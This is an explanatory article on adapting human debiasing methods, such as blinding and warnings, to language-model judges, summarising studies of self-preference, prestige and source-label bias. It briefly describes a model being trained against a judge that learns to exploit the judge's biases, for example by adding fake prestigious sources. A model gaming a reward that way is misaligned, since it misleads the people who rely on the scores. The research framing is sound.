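# Human Debiasing Techniques Applied to Language Model Judges

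## What are human debiasing techniques, and why try them on model judges?

Debiasing techniques aim to make a judgment less biased by changing its information, instructions, incentives or procedure. An orchestra uses one when it seats candidates behind a screen at an audition, and so does a teacher who writes the marking scheme before reading any exams. Psychologists have tested such techniques on people for about half a century, with mixed success. In the 2020s, it became common to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to grade answers and rank one another. Their verdicts shift with names, layouts and fake references much as human verdicts do, so engineers have begun to try the psychologists' techniques on them.

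### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model used to score an answer or choose the better of two. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the scoring of a single answer as y = LLM(I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q is the question, R is the response and y is the score, such as 7 out of 10. Pairwise comparison adds a second response, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂), and y is then a choice between the two (some set-ups also allow a tie). Ye and colleagues ran most of their tests on pairs because single scores change easily with the surrounding text when the judge has no reference answer.

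Apart from what it learned in training, a model judge has only its prompt to work from. It has no memory of the last candidate and no information about the author beyond what the text reveals. Some human debiasing techniques are therefore very easy to copy, because whoever writes the prompt controls what information the judge gets.

Developers use model judges in benchmarks, where they replace human raters on questions whose answers have no single correct wording. They also use them to filter data. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to recheck most of the answer pairs in its test set and dropped any pair on which the model's verdict no longer matched the human one. Judges can also help train other models, with the judge's score serving as the reward. For this, developers often build specialised judges, called reward models, that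 return only a number. Bias probably does the most harm in training, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates instead of better answers.

### Bias, noise and plain error

Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and a judge scores it five times, giving 5, 7, 6, 7 and 5. The average is 6, and the scatter around it is noise, which is variation between verdicts on the same item that has no consistent direction. Someone then adds a reference to a book that does not exist, and the five scores become 7, 9, 8, 7 and 9. The scatter is the same, but the average has risen to 8. That 2-point rise is bias, a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something irrelevant to quality. Averaging a hundred runs instead of five would remove nearly all the noise but would not reduce the bias.

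Zhou and colleagues also distinguish bias from error. They treat the verdict as a function of the responses' task-related quality Q, their irrelevant attributes Z and the context C, and define bias as a change in the verdict caused by changing Z or C while Q stays fixed. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it cannot follow the arithmetic has made an error about Q, and there is no reason to expect a debiasing technique to fix it.

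In research on people, bias usually means a departure from an objective standard, as *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) defines it. Open-ended answers seldom come with such a standard. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) lists four ways to show that a judgment is biased: compare judges with each other, compare verdicts with the truth, show that a judge uses a cue it should ignore, or show that it ignores a cue it should use. Experiments on model judges mostly use the third method, which requires no right answer, only agreement that the cue is irrelevant, and people may not agree. For example, a fabricated citation is never a sign that an answer is well founded, but a real one may be, as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) points out.

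The table lists twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested. For each bias, they planted a cue that worked against the better answer and measured the percentage of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The last two columns give that percentage for an early chatbot model and a much stronger model from 2025.

| Bias | What moves the verdict | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
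|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer answer beats a shorter one that is as good or better. | 66.0 | 11.2 |
| Position | An answer gains from its place in the prompt. | 52.8 | 9.6 |
| Concreteness | Figures and technical terms make an answer look stronger. | 45.5 | 1.7 |
| Bandwagon | The prompt says that most people prefer one answer. | 43.6 | 19.5 |
| Formatting | Headings and bold type win points for weak content. | 41.1 | 22.1 |
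| Sycophancy | An answer gains by agreeing with the user or flattering them. | 39.7 | 8.1 |
| Assertiveness | Confident wording beats hedged wording. | 35.3 | 5.9 |
| Authority | An answer gains by citing a prestigious source. | 28.2 | 3.1 |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone changes the verdict. | 22.3 | 5.5 |
| Race | An answer loses after its author mentions their race. | 21.7 | 12.7 |
| Gender | An answer loses after its author mentions their gender. | 16.3 | 10.3 |
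| Superficial reflection | A phrase like "let me think" between two answers favours the later one. | 13.5 | 11.9 |

A few other biases are relevant to the techniques people have tried on model judges. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a previously seen number or label, such as another judge's score. Ye and colleagues add that verdicts can change when the prompt names well-known models instead of using aliases, or discloses that an answer has been revised.

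Which bias is largest depends on the test. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of debiasing strategies on five judges, found effects of 0.10 to 0.76 for style and at most 0.04 for position. Newer models can also be biased. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added fabricated citations and institutional references to wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 21% of pairs, though it might have chosen some of those without the additions.

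### What the human techniques change

In 1982, Baruch Fischhoff reviewed the early work on debiasing people and asked whether the person or the task is at fault for a bias. Soll and colleagues use this distinction to divide remedies into those that train the decision maker and those that change the environment in which the decision is made. *Debiasing Decisions*, a 2015 paper on training people, lists three approaches, which are incentives, better presentation of the choice, and training.

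The distinction between person and task is less clear with a model judge, because an instruction in the prompt is both part of the task and the only training the judge gets while judging. Sorting the techniques by what they change is more useful.

Some debiasing techniques change the information the judge sees. Blinding, for example, hides irrelevant information such as the author's identity, so there is nothing to correct. Other techniques change the instructions. Fischhoff's review covered warnings that a bias may occur and descriptions of its direction, as well as feedback and coaching. Later psychologists added the advice to consider why one's first view might be wrong. Incentives and accountability act on the judge's motivation. Some techniques change the order of steps, as when an examiner sets the criteria before reading any answers. Last, one can collect more verdicts, either from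 a panel or from the same judge a second time. This helps against errors that differ from judge to judge, but much less against errors that all judges share.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, give the usual argument for trying human debiasing techniques on models. Models learn from human writing, which is full of mental shortcuts, so they may pick up the shortcuts along with the language. The techniques are also easy to try, since most need only a different prompt. But a model can show a similar bias for a different reason. Soll and colleagues explain human anchoring partly by memory. A number steers people's memory search towards facts that fit it, and deliberately looking for contrary facts widens the search again. It is an open question whether a number in a prompt affects a model in the same way. Some model biases may have no human origin. The three models tested in *CogBias*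 chose the first-listed option in 77 to 79% of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Huang and colleagues attribute biases of this type to the way developers train models on human feedback.

Fischhoff compared debiasing to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design past its limits to learn when it holds and why. An experimenter who tries to remove a bias learns something about what sustains it, even if the attempt fails. Trying a human technique on a model judge is therefore useful even if the technique doesn't transfer.

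### When can a judge correct itself?

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke gave an influential account of why people so often fail to correct their own biases. They used the term "mental contamination" for an unwanted judgment that results from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control. For example, a manager who argues against hiring a man might later wonder whether his race influenced her impression of him. To correct her judgment, she must be aware of the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to adjust it.

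Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), a blog post, quotes a summary of experiments that made people aware of a contaminating influence. Awareness sometimes removed the bias, sometimes removed part of it, sometimes led to over-correction, and sometimes changed nothing. Over-correction is an adjustment that goes past the unbiased verdict and creates the opposite bias. It appears in studies of priming. People who have kindness on their minds tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but once they realise that an arbitrary event put the idea there, they rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without it.

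It is unclear what these conditions would mean for a language model, especially awareness. Naming the bias in the prompt seems to help. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, a warning about authority cues raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 4 model on the fabricated-citation items from 51.0% to 74.8%. Yet a model can notice a cue and still not class it as an improper influence. When the judges reviewed their own verdicts for bias, they typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased. Of 106 wrong verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, this self-review corrected 28, and the advance warning corrected 62. Zhao and colleagues saw a related pattern in the explanations that judges wrote after choosing an answer with citations. Nearly all of these explanations mentioned the sources, and they often treated them as a merit, praising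 the answer as better supported or easier to verify.

People also detect biases in others that they miss in themselves. Yin and colleagues looked for a similar blind spot in Claude Opus 4.6 by having it review the same verdicts, presented either as its own or as another model's. Accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two presentations.

It is unclear what motivation would mean for a language model judge, which has no pay, career or reputation. A prompt can claim that someone will check the verdict, but this might alter only the tone of the explanation. Training is a more literal substitute. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had a biasing feature, which reduced the judges' biases with little loss of general ability. Motivation alone is not enough in people, because someone who wants to be accurate but is unaware of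 a bias does not know what to correct. A prompt that only asks the judge to try harder might well fail for the same reason.

A standard warning can be wrong about the direction or size of a judge's bias. Of the five judges in *Judging the Judges*, three preferred longer answers, by 0.24 to 0.44, one was close to neutral, and Claude preferred concise ones, by 0.12. An instruction not to reward length would push Claude further from the unbiased verdict. A judge has no evident way to measure the size of its own bias, but the people who run it can measure the average shift over thousands of verdicts and subtract it afterwards, which is rarely done for human interviewers.

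The remaining issue is control. A language model computes its verdict from the whole prompt, so an instruction to ignore a cue leaves the cue in place and adds text meant to counteract it. Only an experiment can show how well that works. Huang and colleagues tried debiasing prompts on three models from 2024. The prompts improved a measure of independence from option order by 40.5 points but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgment problems such as anchoring and sunk costs. The researchers also intervened inside the network, which nobody can do with a person. Prompts that trigger a bias and prompts that discourage it produce different patterns in the model's internal activations, and a simple classifier distinguished them with 97.8% accuracy on average. Shifting the activations away from the biased pattern cut the share of biased responses by 26 to 32%. For one of the models, however, the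 correction for judgment biases lowered performance on other tasks by up to 19 points.

### How to test a debiasing technique

The effect of a cue is the difference between a judge's verdicts on the same item with and without the cue. To test whether an intervention removes this effect, the experimenter has to compare that difference with and without the intervention, which requires verdicts under four conditions. If A and B are the ordinary scores without and with the cue, and C and D are the corresponding scores under the intervention, then the bias is B − A without the intervention and D − C with it.

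The table uses the earlier example of the answer that deserves a 6. The first row shows the ordinary prompt, and the other rows each show a possible result of telling the judge to disregard citations.

| Prompt and outcome | No citation | Fabricated citation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Intervention, full correction | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Intervention, under-correction | 6 | 7 | +1 |
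| Intervention, over-correction | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Intervention, harsher judge | 4 | 6 | +2 |

In the bottom row, the judge has become 2 points harsher towards every answer, and the fake citation still raises the score by as much as before. The cited answer now gets the 6 it deserves, so anyone who checks only the cited answers would wrongly conclude that the bias has been fully corrected.

Accuracy in pairwise comparison can mislead in the same way. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 80% of clean pairs, and in 60% of pairs where the worse answer carries a fake citation. An instruction to reason step by step raises these to 90% and 70%. Accuracy on the pairs with a fake citation has risen by 10 points, but the fake citation still lowers accuracy by 20 points.

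The main results of Yin and colleagues have this gap, since for every bias except position they give accuracy only on items that carry the cue. The warning may have made the judge less swayed by fake authority, or it may have made the judge check facts more carefully in general. In their authority test, the wrong answer always has the citations and the right answer never does, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would score 100%. They report that self-review did not turn correct verdicts into wrong ones, and conclude that over-correction does not explain why it did worse than the warning. But over-correction would produce correct verdicts on these items. To detect it, a test must also include pairs in which the better answer carries the cue.

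Accuracy and bias can come apart between judges too. Zhou and colleagues define a bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts correct without the cue and wrong with it) ÷ (verdicts correct without the cue)

Two reward models in their study had nearly the same accuracy on clean pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%. Their sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4%.

Even this measure picks up some noise, because a judge whose verdicts vary between runs will lose some correct ones even if the cue has no effect. One safeguard is to count changes in both directions. Under the planted cues, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, so the changes were mostly for the worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. Its sensitivity rate of 10.2% therefore overstates the harm, because the net loss was 93 verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2%. Another safeguard, used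 by Ye and colleagues, is to run the judge a second time on the unchanged item. If a judge agrees with itself in 95% of repeats without a cue and 93% of repeats with one, the cue accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the disagreement.

A correction can also destroy information without creating an opposite bias. Zhao and colleagues gave judges five increasingly strict prompts, from a plain request for a preference to a rule requiring a tie unless the answers differed in substance. With the plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of pairs whose content was identical. Stricter prompts suppressed that preference, and the judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy on clear cases.

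The damage appeared on subtler pairs, where both answers reached the correct conclusion but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting argument. Two human annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. On the fourth rung, which told judges to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and declared a tie in the rest. On the strictest rung, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time. Judges on that rung were also told to call ties, which partly explains the 2%, so the fourth rung is better evidence. In MacCoun's terms, the judges began to miss a good cue when they stopped using a bad one.

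Changing the information given to the judge worked better than changing its instructions. Zhao and colleagues had a model rewrite both answers as plain records that left out the citations but noted each step of support, and the judge then compared the records. The three commercial judges chose the complete answer in 97 to 100% of pairs. This took about four times the usual number of tokens, the units of text that models process. Since the records note missing support, the rewriting step may already do part of the judging.

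## Does hiding the author's name make a model judge fairer?

Blinding is the simplest way to change the information a judge gets. Orchestras and scientific journals have used blinding with human judges for decades, and their experience shows what it can achieve and why it is hard to carry out.

### Blind auditions and blind peer review

Until the 1970s, music directors handpicked most members of the great American orchestras, largely from the male students of a few teachers. Orchestras then opened up their auditions, and most put a screen between the player and the jury. Some also rolled out a carpet so that the jury could not tell a candidate's sex from the sound of footsteps. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) measured the effect of the screens using audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians. Many had played in several auditions, so Goldin and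 Rouse could compare the same person's results with and without a screen. They found that a screen improved a woman's chances of passing a preliminary round when there was no semifinal, and greatly improved her chances of winning a final. They estimated that screens explain about a third of the rise in women's share of new hires.

The evidence from the orchestra study is weaker than its fame suggests. The paper's last paragraph, quoted in Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), puts the gain at 50% in certain preliminary rounds and "severalfold" in finals. Hot Air (2019), a political blog, quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's objection that the standard errors behind the 50% are large and that the conclusion should have given them. The paper's abstract does report large standard errors, along with one persistent effect in the opposite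 direction. In the raw figures, women did worse behind the screen. Screens may have attracted weaker candidates, so there is good reason to compare each musician with herself, but that estimate depends on the smaller group who auditioned both with and without a screen. The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) correctly replies that noisy data do not prove there was no discrimination, but the orchestra study is still only suggestive evidence.

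Peer review provides more direct evidence, because experimenters can show reviewers the same paper with different names on it, or with none. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023) summarise several studies in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), 58.8% of reviewers recommended acceptance when the paper carried a Nobel laureate's name, compared with 9.9% when it carried a junior scholar's. At the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found that reviewers who saw the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors than reviewers who did not. Simcoe and Waguespack studied proposals for internet standards, some of which listed authors only as "et al." Hiding a high-status name this way lowered a proposal's chance of publication significantly more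 than hiding a low-status one.

Anonymising work for human reviewers also takes a lot of time and is often incomplete. According to Smirnova and colleagues, one team needed two to eight hours to remove identifying details from a single grant proposal, plus two to four hours to check it. IOP Publishing, a large physics publisher, found that about half the manuscripts sent to its journals that required anonymisation still contained clues to identity. It estimated that full enforcement would take editors 1,878 hours a year, so it began encouraging authors to anonymise their papers without checking whether they had. This still helped somewhat. Across 57 journals, acceptances rose by 5.6% for first authors with no citations and fell by 4.6% for those with 1 to 100. The change for the most cited authors was small and not statistically significant.

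### What "yours" and "another model's" do to a score

It is hard to test how authorship affects a model judge, because a judge that prefers its own answer may have written a better one, and an answer's style can reveal its author without any label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, a 2026 study from the South Korean university KAIST, Chae, Kim and colleagues dealt with the style problem by having models judge lists instead of prose.

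Ten models each chose 20 items from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 selections. Because the constraints were prewritten, no selection contained a model's own wording, but the models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, dimensionality (how much the elements depend on one another) and tellability (whether the story is worth telling).

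In the first experiment, the selections had no labels. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The largest gap, 1.09 points, belonged to Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. To separate self-preference from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = β₀ + βₛ × self + judge + selector + selection

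where "self" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms absorb the judge's severity, the general quality of the selecting model's choices, and the peculiarities of the individual selection. What remains in βₛ is self-preference. It came to 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 after the researchers excluded two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. Dropping two judges would be a weak basis for the conclusion, but the researchers also fitted a version that kept all ten and let self-preference vary between them. It showed no significant average effect either. It did show large differences between judges, so an average near zero doesn't clear each of them.

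For the second experiment, the researchers made 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored almost identically when neither had a label. The judge then scored every selection three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with "another language model", so one label was true and the other false. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the self-label than under the other-label, and the difference ranged from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. The real source made a difference of 0.02 points, which was not significant. Under the self-label, the judges' own selections averaged 4.92 and the other models' selections 4.91.

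The unlabelled scores show whether the self-label raised scores or the other-label lowered them. The first column of figures below gives the gap in the first experiment before adjusting for quality. The other two show how far each label moved the average score.

| Judge | Own minus others', unlabelled | Shift under "your own" | Shift under "another model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
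| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Six judges significantly raised scores under the self-label and lowered them under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. When a model reviews and improves its own drafts, the prompt usually makes clear whose drafts they are, so this bias may be present even if no one added a label on purpose.

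Story constraints are an unusual thing to grade, so Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with research proposals, after using a separate model to make the proposals' style more uniform. On a ten-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A label can therefore raise some scores and lower others within the same review.

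These labels did not name a model. A real name may also affect scores through the model's reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on three commercial judges in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

### Affiliation, gender and seniority

Scientific papers are a natural place to test labels that people care about, since conferences have begun to use models in reviewing. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, adapted a method from hiring research, in which employers receive identical CVs under different names. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten recent articles from the journal *PNAS* under 40 invented names and four real affiliations, which were Harvard, Stanford and a little-known public university in each of Massachusetts and California. The model acted as both editor and reviewer. Because it keeps no memory between requests,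 the researchers could submit the same paper thousands of times, which would be impossible with a human editor.

A less prestigious affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, which is barely significant (p = 0.045). The drop in the editor's score appeared in all three fields and remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gender and race had average effects of at most 0.3%, but the effect of gender depended on the university's prestige. The gap between women and men in rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the two lesser-known universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

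These effects are small, but all ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few verdicts were borderline enough for a name to change them. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker papers. This seems likely, but their data cannot show it.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, covered more models and included rejected papers. Nine models rated 252 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with the author's affiliation set to one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. The researchers recorded two kinds of rating. The stated rating is the whole number the model writes. The token-level rating uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible number r before it writes one:

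token-level rating = Σ r × P(r)

A judge that assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a 7 outputs a 6, but its token-level rating, the probability-weighted average, is 6.4. If the name of a famous university raises the probability of a 7 to 45%, the token-level rating rises to 6.45 but the judge still outputs a 6.

The table shows how often each type of university got the higher rating for the same accepted paper. The last column leaves out ties and gives the highly ranked universities' share of the remaining comparisons, calculated from the published percentages. Gemini and GPT-4o mini have only stated ratings.

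| Model | Stated: high / low / tie (%) | Token-level: high / low / tie (%) | High-ranked share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 | 74% stated, 72% token-level |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 | 72% stated, 69% token-level |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 | 70% stated, 63% token-level |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 | 61% stated, 67% token-level |
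| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | – | 71% stated |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | – | 77% stated |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to appear neutral while still having a preference. Rounding is a simpler explanation, because whole-number ratings produce ties whenever an affiliation moves a rating by less than a point, and decimals break those ties. Without the ties, the lean towards highly ranked universities is about as strong in the stated ratings as in the token-level ones. Counting wins also ignores their size, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a full point. Still, the token-level figures show that affiliation affects far more verdicts than the stated ratings indicate, which matters to anyone who uses the average as the score.

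Other signs of status had similar effects. For accepted papers, several of the larger models gave a senior researcher a higher stated rating than an undergraduate in 25 to 45% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. An author with 100 publications at top venues was rated above one with none in 20 to 50% of comparisons. Gender effects were smaller and differed between models. Mistral Small, for example, tended to favour women. In its final decisions, QwQ 32B accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when they came from highly ranked universities and 17.5% when they came from lower-ranked ones. Some reviews mention the affiliation openly, including one that says "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

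A weak reputation may affect a model's scores more than a strong one. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) gave four models abstracts with an impressive CV, an unimpressive CV or a famous name. Unimpressive CVs changed scores most consistently. However, their detailed analysis looked for losses only among the highest-scoring abstracts and for gains only among the lowest. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle when anything in the prompt changes, so the author information may not have caused all of these shifts.

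### When a nationality changes the question

The largest effects come from political texts. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from vaccination to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt gave no source, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or a language model.

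When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points on average across all topics and 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not significant. The University of Zurich's news article *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* mentions reductions of up to 75%, but those are extreme cases rather than the average.

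DeepSeek's explanations suggest how this happens. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models adopt the view they expect from the supposed author and judge the text by it. If so, the label leads the model to judge whether that person would make the argument rather than whether the argument is good.

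This fits the topics where the effect appeared, which a general dislike of Chinese authors would not explain. When the author was Chinese, DeepSeek's agreement also fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose slightly on Gaza. Environmental topics showed no visible effect.

The models rated how much they agreed with a text, which is different from rating its quality, though many people who use models to moderate or rank content will not separate the two. The high agreement among the four models without labels also does not show that their verdicts were unbiased, since models that share a political leaning would agree too.

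The self-label also had a different effect here than in the KAIST experiment. When the prompt said that the rater had written the statement itself, agreement fell in three of the four models. The models were older, the task was different, and the labels named particular models, any of which could explain the difference. Nobody can therefore assume the direction of a label's effect without measuring it for the judge and task at hand.

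### Why removing a label needs no cooperation from the judge

Blinding requires none of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias, not even awareness of it. Suppose T is the text of an answer and L is the label attached to it. The bias that the label causes is the difference between the average scores for the same text under two labels:

bias = E[score | T, L = a] − E[score | T, L = b]

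A model judge computes its score from the prompt. If the author label L is not in the prompt, the average score for a text T is E[score | T] under either label, so the difference between the two averages is exactly zero. This holds however prejudiced the judge is, and it still holds if the prejudice reverses in the next version of the model. Leaving the label in the prompt and telling the judge to ignore it does not guarantee this.

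Removing the author's name may not blind human reviewers. They may have heard the work at a conference, or they can look it up, and nobody can check their memories for the name. A model judge without search tools has only the prompt and its training. Howell and colleagues therefore argue that an engineer can, at least in theory, blind a model mechanically and verifiably. The engineer can search the full prompt for the author's name.

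Hiding the author's name guarantees only that the model can't see what the engineer removed. Names can remain in file names, email addresses, acknowledgements and links, and an instruction to improve "your previous answer" also identifies the author. The writing itself may reveal the author even after every label is deleted.

Author labels also have to be removed from every answer. If only some answers have labels, a missing label becomes a clue. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges ranked expert sources first, followed by human, language model and unknown sources. People can draw the same inference when well-known authors keep their names on their papers and obscure ones remove theirs, because an anonymous paper then looks like an obscure author's work.

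Blinding can also raise or lower scores overall. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, adding any author identity reduced rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, more than three times the effect of prestige. Three of the four models in Germani and Spitale's study agreed most with statements that had no source, while the fourth, o3-mini, agreed least with them. These shifts affect everyone's score, so they don't favour one author over another, but a pass mark chosen for labelled answers may be wrong for unlabelled ones.

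### When the source is real evidence

The main objection to blinding is that a source can tell the judge something true. A dosage recommendation from a national medicines agency is more likely to be correct than the same sentence from an anonymous forum post, and a reader who can't check the dosage would be foolish to ignore the difference. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much weight a source deserves. If judges read quality with some error, and both quality and error follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

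estimate = w × impression of the text + (1 − w) × average quality of the source

w = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of the reading error)

where the variance of true quality is the variance among works from the same source. Suppose a text gives the impression of a 6, and its source's work averages either 8 or 4. If the judge reads accurately and w is 0.9, the estimates are 6.2 and 5.8, so hiding the source costs almost nothing. If the judge can check very little and w is 0.5, they are 7 and 5. Source information is therefore most useful where the text cannot support its own claims, as with a news report, a laboratory measurement or a promise to carry out a project. For a proof that the judge can check line by line, it adds little.

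Howell and colleagues reply that affiliation carried no information in their audit, because the papers were identical and only the names changed. That reply is incomplete, because nothing in the model's input showed that the affiliations were random. A rational reviewer who could not inspect the raw data might also trust the Harvard version slightly more. Experiments with random labels show that a judge uses the label, but not whether it would be wrong to use a genuine one.

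There are better reasons to doubt that model judges use sources in line with the formula. If GPT-4o-mini treated affiliation as a sign of laboratory resources, the penalty for a little-known university should be largest in biology, where those resources matter most. The penalty in the editor's scores was instead largest in the social sciences, at 1.7%, compared with 1.1% in biology and 0.5% in the physical sciences. Rejection recommendations increased most in biology, which would fit the resource explanation, but that result was not significant.

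The models' assumptions about sources can also be false, and a judge with false assumptions would make errors even if it weighted them properly. Howell and colleagues asked a related OpenAI model to invent CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure far more often to people at the prestigious universities, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% in national data.

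In the KAIST experiment, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections lower than other models' when there were no labels. Both raised their scores when they saw the label "your own selection", although for these two judges that label should count against a selection, if it counts at all.

Even an accurate average can be unfair to an individual. A good paper from a weak department loses points because of the department's other work, and if reviewers do this at every stage of a career, the gap between departments grows. An organisation might accept that unfairness when screening medical advice but not when awarding prizes. The choice depends on whether the judge is meant to estimate if a claim is true or assess how well it is argued.

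Hiding useful information can even increase bias. "Ban the box" rules, which are meant to help Black applicants, stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Smirnova and colleagues cite evidence that the rules widened the racial gap in employment because employers who could no longer see criminal records used race to guess who had one. A model judge that can't see a text's source might similarly give more weight to confident wording or length. Anyone who hides sources from a judge on a task where they matter should check whether its other biases have grown.

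A source is useful evidence only if someone has verified it. Anyone can type "Harvard Medical School" above an answer, and a model being trained against a judge could learn to do so. If the source is genuine and relevant, the judge can first score the text without it, and the people running the judge can then adjust the score using that source's measured record of accuracy. That way, they can see how much weight the source gets and correct it. An easier check is to run the same evaluation with and without the source, as the University of Zurich article recommends. The difference shows how much the label changed the verdict, and a person can then decide whether the source deserved that much influence.

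## Can a model judge be blinded to its own writing?

Deleting an author's name leaves the author's wording, formatting and opinions in the prompt. When a model judges its own answers, these may be enough to influence the verdict. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

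rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge whose model wrote it

A positive value means the judge placed its own answer nearer the top than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places, out of a possible seven, and all eight judges had a positive average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest average: it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, and the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

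For 200 of the questions, the researchers also ran the test with the models' names showing. The average bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without, so hiding the names didn't reduce it. In the KAIST experiment, average self-preference disappeared without labels, but those judges scored lists of prewritten sentences.

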